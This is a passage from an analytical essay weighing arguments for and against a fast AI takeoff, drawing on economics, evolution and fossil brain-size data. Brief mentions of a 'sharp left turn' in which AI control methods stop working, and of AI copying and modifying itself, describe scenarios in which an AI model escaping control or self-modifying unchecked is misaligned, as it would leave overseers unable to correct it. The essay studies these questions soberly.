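The point also doesn't show that a better brain would have had a large effect. To show that, Yudkowsky has to rely on a single comparison, between the top and middle rows, where a change of brain had an immense effect once there was a library to use.

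Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s. They had measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the American central bank was holding inflation down. When the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that a trend can't be projected through a change in the conditions that produced it. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every 18 months. Engineers who thought at human speed produced that trend. If they ran on their own chips and thought twice as fast after each doubling, the next doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many would fit into three years. He expects physical limits to prevent this, but he thinks any sensible model of chip-making should have progress speed up when the researchers think faster.

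Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning because he thinks it is easy to invent hidden quantities such as "difficulty" or "optimisation power". He argues that people should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones, and he prefers to compare a coming AI transition with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky answers that everyone who reasons this way picks different past cases and gets a different forecast. Both complaints seem right. The constant-factor point is a good reason not to extend the old trend unchanged, but it doesn't provide a new one.

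People alive at the same time differ in innate ability but can draw on the same accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was not visibly much larger than average but whose scientific output was far more than twice an average person's. This is some evidence that small differences in brains can produce large differences in results, but nobody knows how much of von Neumann's lead was innate. Vinding adds that mathematical genius is not a general ability to achieve goals. He cites von Neumann's reported enthusiasm for dropping bombs today rather than tomorrow as a reason he would have been a poor choice to lead a world takeover.

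Yudkowsky's chess evidence that one excellent mind can beat thousands of ordinary ones is also weaker than it appears. He acknowledges in a later note that Kasparov was apparently reading his opponents' online discussions during the game, while they had no access to his thinking.

### The minimum needed for a civilisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a different reason to expect plenty of room above the human level. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) calls brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. In the copy on Edge, the website that had asked him what would change everything, he adds that this limit, unlike the speed of light, is not fixed for ever.

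His 2014 book of the same name, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, describes people as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well adapted to it.

The timing makes this plausible. Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to raise a species' intelligence noticeably, but a civilisation can spread over the planet in a few thousand. The first species clever enough to build a civilisation would therefore do so long before it could evolve to be much cleverer.

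*Homo sapiens* lived for more than 200,000 years without farms, which complicates the story. Perhaps brains kept improving during that time, or perhaps they were already good enough and people still lacked the right climate, a large enough population or enough accumulated skill. In the second case, the minimum intelligence needed isn't fixed, because it depends on what else a species has. The delay is still short compared with the six or seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, so Bostrom could be roughly right.

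Even if he is right, the claim shows only that people are probably not the cleverest creatures possible, and few would say they are. It does not show how much more a cleverer creature could achieve, because the intelligence needed to start a civilisation may have little to do with how much each further gain in intelligence would add.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad focuses on the value of further improvements. He considers long-sustained, accelerating growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he sees several reasons to expect growth to slow. He does not say an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

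First, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteenfold, and they kept Moore's law going only by using vastly more money and labour.

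Bottlenecks are another reason. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. Some slow parts of AI development are physical, such as mining materials and building factories and power stations. Physical laws also set limits, and Thorstad notes that the best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

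This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are defined so that a linear rise in rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad can reasonably ask what unit of intelligence people who expect an explosion are using, but without one, calling the growth of intelligence linear is no better defined than calling it explosive.

Thorstad's evidence about ideas is stronger, but it all comes from human researchers, so the constant-factor point applies to it too. He anticipates this reply and argues that easy ideas run out like fish in a pond, no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but better researchers may still find the difficult ideas fast enough to sustain rapid progress. Chips kept improving exponentially even as chip research became eighteen times less productive, because research effort grew faster than the difficulty. If machines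 did the research, each improvement in them would add to the effort. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one follows depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, a condition that can be stated exactly in growth models.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which used its own chips to design better ones. Despite this direct feedback loop, Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company became larger. Yudkowsky could reply that the same human brains remained in the loop, but factories and customers were also part of it, and smarter engineers would still have had to wait for both.

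One of Yudkowsky's expectations also supports Thorstad. In 2013 he wrote that if pure thought could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, but no one has built molecular factories since. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was thinking of a far more capable machine than AlphaFold, but it suggests that a cognitive breakthrough doesn't always lead quickly to a physical one.

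Thorstad also objects to the evidence Chalmers gives for his premise. Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this is one early point on a curve, from a time when easy discoveries were plentiful, and can't show how the curve continues. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

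Thorstad raises a similar objection to Bostrom's argument. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom supports his hope that recalcitrance will fall by suggesting that machine intelligence has doubled every 18 months. Thorstad thinks the record of hardware shows the opposite, with each gain in intelligence harder to achieve than the last.

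The complaint about Turing also applies to Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution. Several million years of hominid evolution are better evidence than one mathematician, but they too cover a single stretch of the curve, all of it at or below the human level. The evidence supports large returns from ape to human, but it doesn't establish that those returns would continue through many further rounds of improvement. Thorstad is right that the burden of proof for that step remains with those who predict an explosion.

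### Minds on their own

Vinding's more basic objection is that the human brain "does not accomplish much in isolation". He makes the same point by comparing thirty people with thirty chimpanzees. He agrees that human history contains recursive improvement, in which better knowledge led to better instruments and these led to better knowledge. But he thinks this happened between and around brains, and that the individual brain was never the main driver. He adds that brain power alone won't save someone without arms or legs from a lion.

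In the library example, Vinding is comparing the two upper rows of the left-hand column, people and chimpanzees without a library. Both achieve very little, but without a library we can't tell how well either would use one. A new machine wouldn't start in that column, because its builders can give it, on its first day, most of what people have written.

The objection defeats the claim that better brains were mainly responsible for human progress, but not the weaker claim that a better brain was necessary, which Vinding accepts. If either the human brain or accumulated knowledge were removed, almost none of that progress would remain, so it makes no sense to give one of them 80 per cent of the credit and the other 20.

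Vinding can still rely on his argument that some steps, such as becoming able to share knowledge, happen only once. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously and gives an example that supports it. In his example, a thousand creatures that share a little of what they know outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand perfect sharers could not outdo a hundred million that share a little.

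He answers that people may have only just crossed the threshold. They pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to start again, whereas machines could copy whole skills. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which would be surprising if crossing the threshold had captured most of the benefit. He also doubts that people can already think about anything thinkable. Many have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, so there is probably room for minds that find it easy, and for others that can grasp things no person can. This doesn't prove that a second threshold exists, but it would be odd if such a young species had already crossed the last one.

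The comparison with chimpanzees also bears on who would share in the gains. Yudkowsky argues that the most advanced country doesn't race ever further ahead of the rest because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, largely because China could import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees fell further and further behind humans because the genes for better brains did not cross between the species. Improvements to an AI could follow either pattern. A published method soon reaches every competitor, as farming and printing did, but a company that keeps its methods and trained models secret might hold its lead much longer.

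## The view that human history is a poor guide to machines

Vinding and Yudkowsky disagree about what drove human progress, but both use human history to forecast machine intelligence. Other writers think it is a poor guide because two conditions that shaped it don't apply to machines. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, whether or not those traits helped anyone invent things, and most of what a person learned was lost when they died. AI developers choose what they want a system to be good at, and they can store everything it has learned.

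### What selection rewarded

Christiano (2018) points out in *Takeoff speeds* that the ancestors of chimpanzees had to survive and reproduce as apes, which had little to do with inventing tools, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things may have been available for a long time without spreading. Once such abilities began to help with survival and reproduction, they could improve very quickly. Technological skill would then jump even though selection remained as gradual as before.

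Christiano, an AI safety researcher, adds that natural selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, though their group may benefit greatly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems, so they will look for changes that make systems more useful and adopt them early. He therefore expects a slightly worse version to come before any very powerful AI and to transform the world almost as much.

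His "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas output growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double. He gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

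When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the argument in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because their minds aren't general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved to do any of them. Human brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet they could learn all three. He concluded that a small addition to an ape's design had opened up many fields at once, and that engineers might find a similar addition, regardless of what natural selection was rewarding when the first one appeared.

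He also called Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering would remove a reason to expect a jump without giving a reason to expect a smooth curve. Christiano expects smooth progress by default because most technologies develop that way. Yudkowsky replied that small differences in design often make large differences in effect, and asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

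Christiano's side looks better on one point now than it did in 2021, because AI systems without full human generality can already do valuable work. Yudkowsky had asked where the chimpanzees were that could get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and AI has since produced something of the kind. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that current methods still fall short of human-level general intelligence, yet they list among AI's recent feats the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for such systems, since he thought models like GPT-3 might spread across many fields by learning shallow patterns from huge amounts of text. But he argued that a deeper kind of generality also exists, and that developers might find it before shallow systems had much effect on the economy.

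Engineers can also overlook useful changes. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone studying apes, with no example of cultural learning to go by, would have predicted how much it could do.

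He sees two further ways in which AI might jump. First, if a new idea makes computing power more effective rather than replacing it, an idea that researchers miss for ten years will have a larger effect when they find it, because they will have far more computing power to use it with. Second, developers don't design a neural network in detail. They train it on whatever they can measure, so it may gain abilities they weren't aiming for, much as evolution produced abilities that weren't directly selected for. But Ngo notes that people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI, which lets developers sell it early, whereas an animal has to do everything well enough to stay alive.

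A comment under his essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps*, narrows the disagreement to whether human developers would fail to find changes to AI equivalent to simple changes to apes. Those simple changes to apes very probably existed, because people would hardly have evolved without them.

### Learning that outlives the learner

Culture may explain why such a small change to the brain let humans work in so many fields. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that it does, and that AI developers have already benefited from culture.

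The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares and his colleagues at MIRI. It refers to a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods that kept it under control stop working. The usual argument for expecting one is an analogy with evolution, which slowly built brains that then learned far faster than evolution could improve them. Training an AI is also a slow process that builds a learner. If that learner started to gain abilities by itself, it might advance much faster than training could improve it, as civilisation advanced much faster than evolution.

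Pope explains the human case with arithmetic. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second for a generation of 20 years. It makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes a single step. In most animals, nearly all this learning is lost when the learner dies. If people pass on even one part in 10,000, culture still moves around 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope argues that the great acceleration in human history came from passing on learning that would otherwise have been lost, and that it required no sudden improvement in the brain.

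The figure of one part in 10,000 is illustrative rather than measured, and the result depends entirely on it. If only one part in 1.2 billion survived, culture would be no faster than evolution. Early toolmakers went hundreds of thousands of years with little improvement, so the surviving share was presumably tiny for most of the human past. It must have risen since then, and Pope's arithmetic doesn't explain why.

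Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than training millions of tiny models, deleting them all and making one small change to the next batch. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but he says each uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even reusing their training perfectly would save little.

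Pope still doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out the data they need to learn a new skill. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study beforehand because researchers can experiment with weak versions.

Critics object to Pope's account of animals. Some birds teach their young to find food, and some mammals pass on migration routes. If passing on learning were enough to set off explosive growth, many species should have built civilisations. A defender of Pope can answer that growth requires a channel that can carry more with each generation, and that these channels soon reach their limit. Each generation of lions learns roughly the same hunting methods as the last, which gives it a fixed advantage over lions that learn nothing from their elders.

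That answer is plausible, but it changes the argument. It attributes the difference between people and other animals to the crossing of a threshold, near which a small change can matter enormously. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy. If each attempt to copy a skill has a 90 per cent chance of success, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, so a modest gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill lasts on average. Ngo assigns a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's explanation for the lack of advanced culture in other species, that selection didn't favour cultural skills directly. But he assigns 40 per cent to the possibility that such skills are of little use to animals with weaker general and social abilities. If this second explanation is correct, AI might improve abruptly even if developers aimed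 at the right thing throughout.

No one knows for certain what took people over the threshold, either. The candidates include life in larger groups, competition to outwit other people and selection against aggression. Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI if we understand what caused the human acceleration and that cause is absent from AI. Uncertainty about the cause puts the first condition in doubt.

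Pope illustrates his rule with a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that the same rule would exclude most historical comparisons. He also asks what to think if the reckless company had built the world's best cars and come to dominate the market. Pope's rule is sound for someone who is sure of the mechanism, but anyone who is only fairly sure should still give the human case some weight, though less than the original argument did.

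### Three ways to improve

Genewein and colleagues still use the human case. They divide recursive improvement into three channels (change of design, accumulation of reusable data, and division of labour) and ask how each might work in machines.

People's design is set by their genes, which change over many generations, whereas developers, and increasingly AI systems, can directly alter a machine's code, training methods and hardware. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best results. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to production chip circuits. Because a machine's design can change so quickly, Genewein and colleagues think design changes could play a much larger role for AI than they have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

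That would weaken the argument from accumulated culture, which relies on the history of a species whose design barely changed. But as Ngo notes, the numbers inside a neural network are largely opaque even to its builders, and an AI that read its own might understand them no better at first. It could still copy itself and test changes on the copies, which, as Yudkowsky stresses, people can't do.

The second channel, reusable data, was the one that helped people most in recent history, through textbooks, tools and encyclopedias. For machines, it includes anything that saves later thought, such as proofs, software, simulators and a system's own notes. Developers can also train the next model on what the last one produced. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, without a change in its design. It played against itself, searched ahead for better moves than its first guesses,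 and trained on the results, so its next search began from better guesses.

Board games suit this method because the rules settle who has won. Elsewhere a system has to judge its own work, and if it can't tell good answers from bad ones, it may train itself on mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible obstacles to recursive improvement. Mathematics and programming should be easier than most fields, since a computer can check many proofs and run tests on code. In business strategy, it may take years to find out whether an answer was good.

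The third factor is division of labour. According to the report, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while growing his own food, even with every relevant book to hand. Specialisation frees resources that support more people, who can then specialise further. Groups of AI agents don't yet gain much from specialisation. They often consist of the same general model with different instructions, and they are faster mainly because many copies work at once.

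Machines may not need specialists as much as people do. People specialise partly because one lifetime is too short to learn everything, and a model that has read a large part of the internet is less limited in this way. But machines could organise larger groups, because an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, without the layers of managers a human one depends on. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of machines will play a major part.

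### What machines can do that brains can't

All three channels depend on some general advantages of digital systems. Genewein and colleagues list six and argue that they all grow with computing power, so that the gap between machines and people would widen as computers improved.

| Advantage | In machines | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds | A single book takes hours |
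| Speed of thought | More computing power can make thinking faster or run more of it in parallel | Neurons work at roughly fixed speeds |
| Memory | Models can memorise large parts of the internet | Working memory holds a few items |
| Change of hardware | A system can move to a better computer | A mind stays with its brain |
| Lossless copying | A copy has everything the original has learned, and its operators can pause or restart it | A child inherits genes but has to learn the rest |
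| Shared experience | Copies of a model can pool the numerical corrections they make as they learn | People have to put what they learned into words |

The differences most relevant to the comparison with human history are that AI systems can be copied and can share what they learn. Every human surgeon takes years to train, but a company that had trained one AI surgeon could run a thousand copies. If each copy then learned something from its own patients, all the others could soon learn it too. Genewein and colleagues therefore find it plausible that the culture of very advanced AI systems would eventually evolve much faster than human culture.

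Genewein and colleagues also caution that a recording of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a learner how to decide. They summarise Neil Lawrence's argument that slow human communication was partly a benefit, because it forced people to form deep models of the world and of one another. Machines that can exchange everything may have less need for such abstractions and may never develop them. Training on human writing does seem to give machines some of them, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure that it gives them enough.

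Speed also helps less when a researcher has to wait for results. A commenter on Pope's essay imagines an AI that takes an hour to plan an experiment with a 75 per cent chance of success, and a person who takes a week to plan one with a 50 per cent chance. Each experiment is a training run that lasts three weeks. The AI then averages 0.75 successes every 21 days and the person 0.5 every 28, so the AI is only twice as productive. This assumes that each runs one experiment at a time. A thousand copies of the AI with enough computers could run a thousand at once, so the advantage would depend heavily on their computing power.

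### Smooth progress or fast progress

Pope and Christiano expect smoother progress from AI than from evolution because people develop AI deliberately and little of its learning is wasted. Yudkowsky starts from much the same differences but expects an intelligence explosion, because a machine could inspect and rebuild itself in ways no person can. Genewein and colleagues think AI abilities could grow explosively, level off fairly soon, or follow a path in between.

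The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about gains that developers have not yet found. Pope doubts that AI training contains an inefficiency as large and as easy to fix as the one culture removed for humans. If he is right, progress should come in many modest steps. But if one overlooked change could produce a very large gain, deliberate development would do little to prevent a jump, and might make it bigger, because fast computers and huge stores of text would already be available.

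Two commenters in the same discussion agree that AI systems learn much less efficiently than brains, but disagree about whether that could change suddenly. One grants that if a system suddenly learned as well as a person, an extremely fast takeoff would follow, because spending a second on each of ten trillion pieces of text would give it the equivalent of about 317,000 years of study. But he doesn't expect the improvement to arrive all at once. The other thinks it might, once someone finds a way for language models to keep learning by themselves as AlphaZero did, since AlphaZero went from beginner to superhuman within days.

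Neither of them has proved fully right since 2023. The sceptic guessed that self-improvement methods would make up only a small fraction of a model's training. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks that models learn by trial and error, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. Yet today's models still have trouble learning continually after release, and this change in training has not produced a leap like AlphaZero's across all fields. That is one case in favour of gradual steps, but it doesn't show that the next method will behave the same way.

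AI could advance quickly even if every step is small. Christiano expects a continuous takeoff to transform the world economy within years, because AI would speed up research and production as it improves.

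## How much brains changed before farming

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if brains improved a good deal between the first hominins (members of the human lineage after it split from chimpanzees) and *Homo sapiens*, while the argument from accumulated culture holds only if they have stayed much the same for the last few tens of thousands of years. Both claims about brains could be true, and skulls are the main evidence for each.

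Brains decay, but the braincase preserves their size and rough shape. Researchers used to make a cast of the inside (an endocast) and measure how much water it displaced. Many now scan the skull and measure the cavity by computer. Either method often requires reconstructing missing bone first. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, mention a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 millilitres by water displacement and 959 by computer, though they think the condition of a skull usually matters more than the method. Their averages for the main species are below.

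| Species | Rough dates (years ago) | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360 to 370 | n/a | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million | 446 | 387 to 550 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 2.5 million | 461 | 400 to 560 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 509 to 687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *H. erectus*) | 1.6 million | 825 | 750 to 900 | 4 |
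| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 780 to 1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165 to 1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier, to 40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172 to 1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285 to 1,775 | 29 |

Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml and those of living people about 1,330 ml, or about 3.3 times as much. That ratio is between Vinding's figure and Yudkowsky's.

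Hominin brains grew very little for the first few million years. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, Weber (2023) plotted the brain volumes of 193 fossils against their ages and used a computer to find where the trend changed. Volume rose by about 25 ml per million years until 2.1 million years ago, and by about 430 ml per million years after that. Some lineages did not follow this trend. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 510 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, made stone tools with a brain of about 430 ml.

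The averages also hide a wide spread. The largest Neanderthal braincase held 568 ml more than the smallest, which is more than the total brain volume of any australopithecine in the table. But nobody thinks those two Neanderthals differed in ability as much as a person and an ape do.

### What volume leaves out

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, and some of the brain growth came with larger bodies. Barras (2024) notes that Lucy, an australopithecine, was only 1.1 metres tall, although brains later kept growing when bodies did not.

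The usual correction for body size divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its weight. Among mammals, the expected mass rises roughly as body mass to the power of two-thirds, so an animal 27 times as heavy as another should have a brain nine times as large. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* puts this ratio at about 7.5 for people, 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees and 2.3 for squirrel monkeys. But when Evan MacLean and his collaborators tested the self-control of 36 species, chimpanzees did far better than squirrel monkeys. The ratio predicted the results poorly, and uncorrected brain volume predicted them best. Correcting for body size may therefore hide differences in brain size that matter for cognition.

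Correcting for body size is also unreliable for fossils, because few skulls are found with enough of the skeleton to estimate body mass. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) relies on a single estimate for the body mass of *Homo heidelbergensis*. It finds that a doubling of body mass goes with about 2.4 times the brain volume among species of *Homo*, compared with 1.7 times among other living primates. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* fit the steeper trend, so their brains are about as small as expected for their small bodies. However, the trend for *Homo* is based on only seven data points.

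### A scaled-up primate brain

Two brains of equal volume can contain very different numbers of neurons. Researchers used to count neurons in thin slices of tissue under a microscope, which was slow and unreliable. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel instead dissolves the brain in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, and a dye shows which nuclei came from neurons. She counts those in a small sample of the liquid and uses the result to estimate the total for the whole brain.

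Neuron counts suggest that rodents and primates add neurons in different ways. A capybara's brain is 190 times as large as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, because the neurons also get bigger. A human brain is about 190 times as heavy as a marmoset's and has 134 times as many neurons, some 86 billion. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 35 kilograms.

Herculano-Houzel (2012) concludes in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, she and her colleagues report that its mass, and the split of its neurons between the cortex and the rest, are as expected for a primate with so many neurons. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts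 it at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. Even the larger prefrontal cortex that Yudkowsky allows for may be part of this general growth. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes a study by Mariana Gabi and colleagues, who found that the prefrontal share of neurons did not increase in human evolution.

The total number of neurons can mislead too. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has around 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

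The well-known human figure is also uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that it comes from four men's brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95 per cent margin of error for a sample that small is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, who led that team, defends the usual figure against these criticisms in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

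Among the five women, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Five brains can't settle much, but they give no reason to think that a somewhat larger human braincase held more neurons. Across living primate species, though, neuron numbers do seem to follow brain volume. If the same was true of hominins, *Australopithecus afarensis* had about a third as many neurons as people do now, and Asian *Homo erectus* nearly three-quarters. But the anthropologist Robert Barton told SAPIENS that he wanted to see more data before accepting the primate trend, since Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

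Her results fit Hanson's view that the human brain has no clearly new architecture, but they don't show that only its size changed. Counting nuclei destroys the wiring, so the method can't show whether the wiring changed. Larger primate brains also have more specialised regions, with about 170 in the cortex of a marmoset, 270 in a macaque and 360 in a person. Primate brains can follow the same rules for adding neurons and still acquire new abilities as they get larger.

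### Steps or a slope

Tattersall and colleagues think brains grew mainly when new species appeared. They find no consistent growth in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared about 600,000 years ago with a much larger brain. One early skull, from Bodo in Ethiopia, held about 1,250 ml. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* compares this with an average of about 883 ml for *Homo erectus* skulls from the last million years, which makes the increase about 40 per cent.

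The *Homo erectus* skulls from Java fit this account less well. Their average brain volume is 917 ml at the oldest site, 986 ml at a later one and 1,148 ml at the youngest, where the skulls are about 110,000 years old. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that the youngest skulls may belong to a different species.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossils and reached the opposite conclusion. They split each fossil's age into the average age of its species and how much older or younger the fossil was than that average. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their bodies than earlier members, which should not happen if brains grew only when new species appeared. After accounting for that trend, they found no further trend from older species to younger ones. Growth within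 species was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The team ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, which differed in the dates, family trees and classification of doubtful fossils.

The body weight data are the weak point. 184 of the 285 fossils had no weight estimate, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range for the species, narrowing the range by date and region where they had enough fossils. Weights assigned this way can't show whether the larger-brained members of a species were also heavier, so the finding that body weight made no difference within species is partly a product of the method. The finding does agree with other studies of living primates, and a second way of filling the gaps gave the same results.

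The other difficulty is deciding where one species ends and the next begins. Tattersall and colleagues believe that current classifications already lump too many species together. If one supposed species is really two in succession, a jump in brain size between them will look like steady growth. Several of the checks by Püschel and colleagues merged species further, which doesn't address this objection. The Püschel analysis is still the more thorough one, and gradual growth that sped up seems more likely.

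On either account, the increase took some two million years, or 80,000 generations, and no single step led from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one. The acceleration also gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that improvements to the brain did not rapidly become harder to find. But the acceleration was in the amount of brain tissue, which may have become easier to sustain. For instance, *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* (2025) links a rise in brain volume after 400,000 years ago to the spread of hearths.

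### When brains reached their present size

Jeffrey Stibel studied about 800 skulls and found that brain growth slowed about 300,000 years ago and that brains were largest about 100,000 years ago, with little sign of a trend toward larger brains since. Only 99 of the skulls came from species other than modern humans, according to *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). Stibel also grouped the fossils into blocks of 100,000 years, so the dates of the slowdown and the peak can't be precise.

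Weber's trend, by contrast, steepens about 113,000 years ago, to roughly 1,760 ml per million years, although the standard error on that date is 64,000 years. The mix of skulls probably explains much of the conflict. Weber pooled Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* and left out the last 10,000 years, and both late Neanderthals and late Ice Age people had unusually large brains. Brian Villmoare, an anthropologist at UNLV, re-examined nearly 1,000 specimens that other researchers had used to argue that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. He found no change in brain size over the past 30,000 years, and probably none over the past 300,000.

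The three can't all be right about the last 100,000 years, but the changes they disagree about are fairly small. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both above the average for living people. One from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, held around 1,450 ml. So some hominins in Africa had brains of present-day size hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

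### Rounder braincases and disputed genes

The shape of the brain kept changing after its size had settled. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) compared endocasts from *Homo sapiens* fossils of different ages with those of living people. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, were as large as modern ones but longer and lower. The rounder modern form developed gradually and came within the present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This overlaps with the period when art and ornaments became common.

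The shift to a rounder braincase is the best candidate for a late biological change, and it weakens any claim that brains have not changed since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Its effect on thinking is unknown. The rounder shape may reflect different growth in regions such as the parietal lobes and cerebellum, but an endocast records only the brain's outer surface. The change was slow, which makes it poor evidence for a single mutation that suddenly produced modern minds.

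Geneticists have looked for such a mutation. The best-known candidate is FOXP2, a gene that causes severe speech difficulties when damaged. The human form of its protein differs from the chimpanzee form at two points, and in 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues estimated that the human form had spread through the population within the last 200,000 years. Neanderthal DNA later turned out to contain the same two changes. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse set of living people and found no evidence of recent selection on the gene. FOXP2 still matters for speech, but these two findings removed most of the evidence that it was a late trigger.

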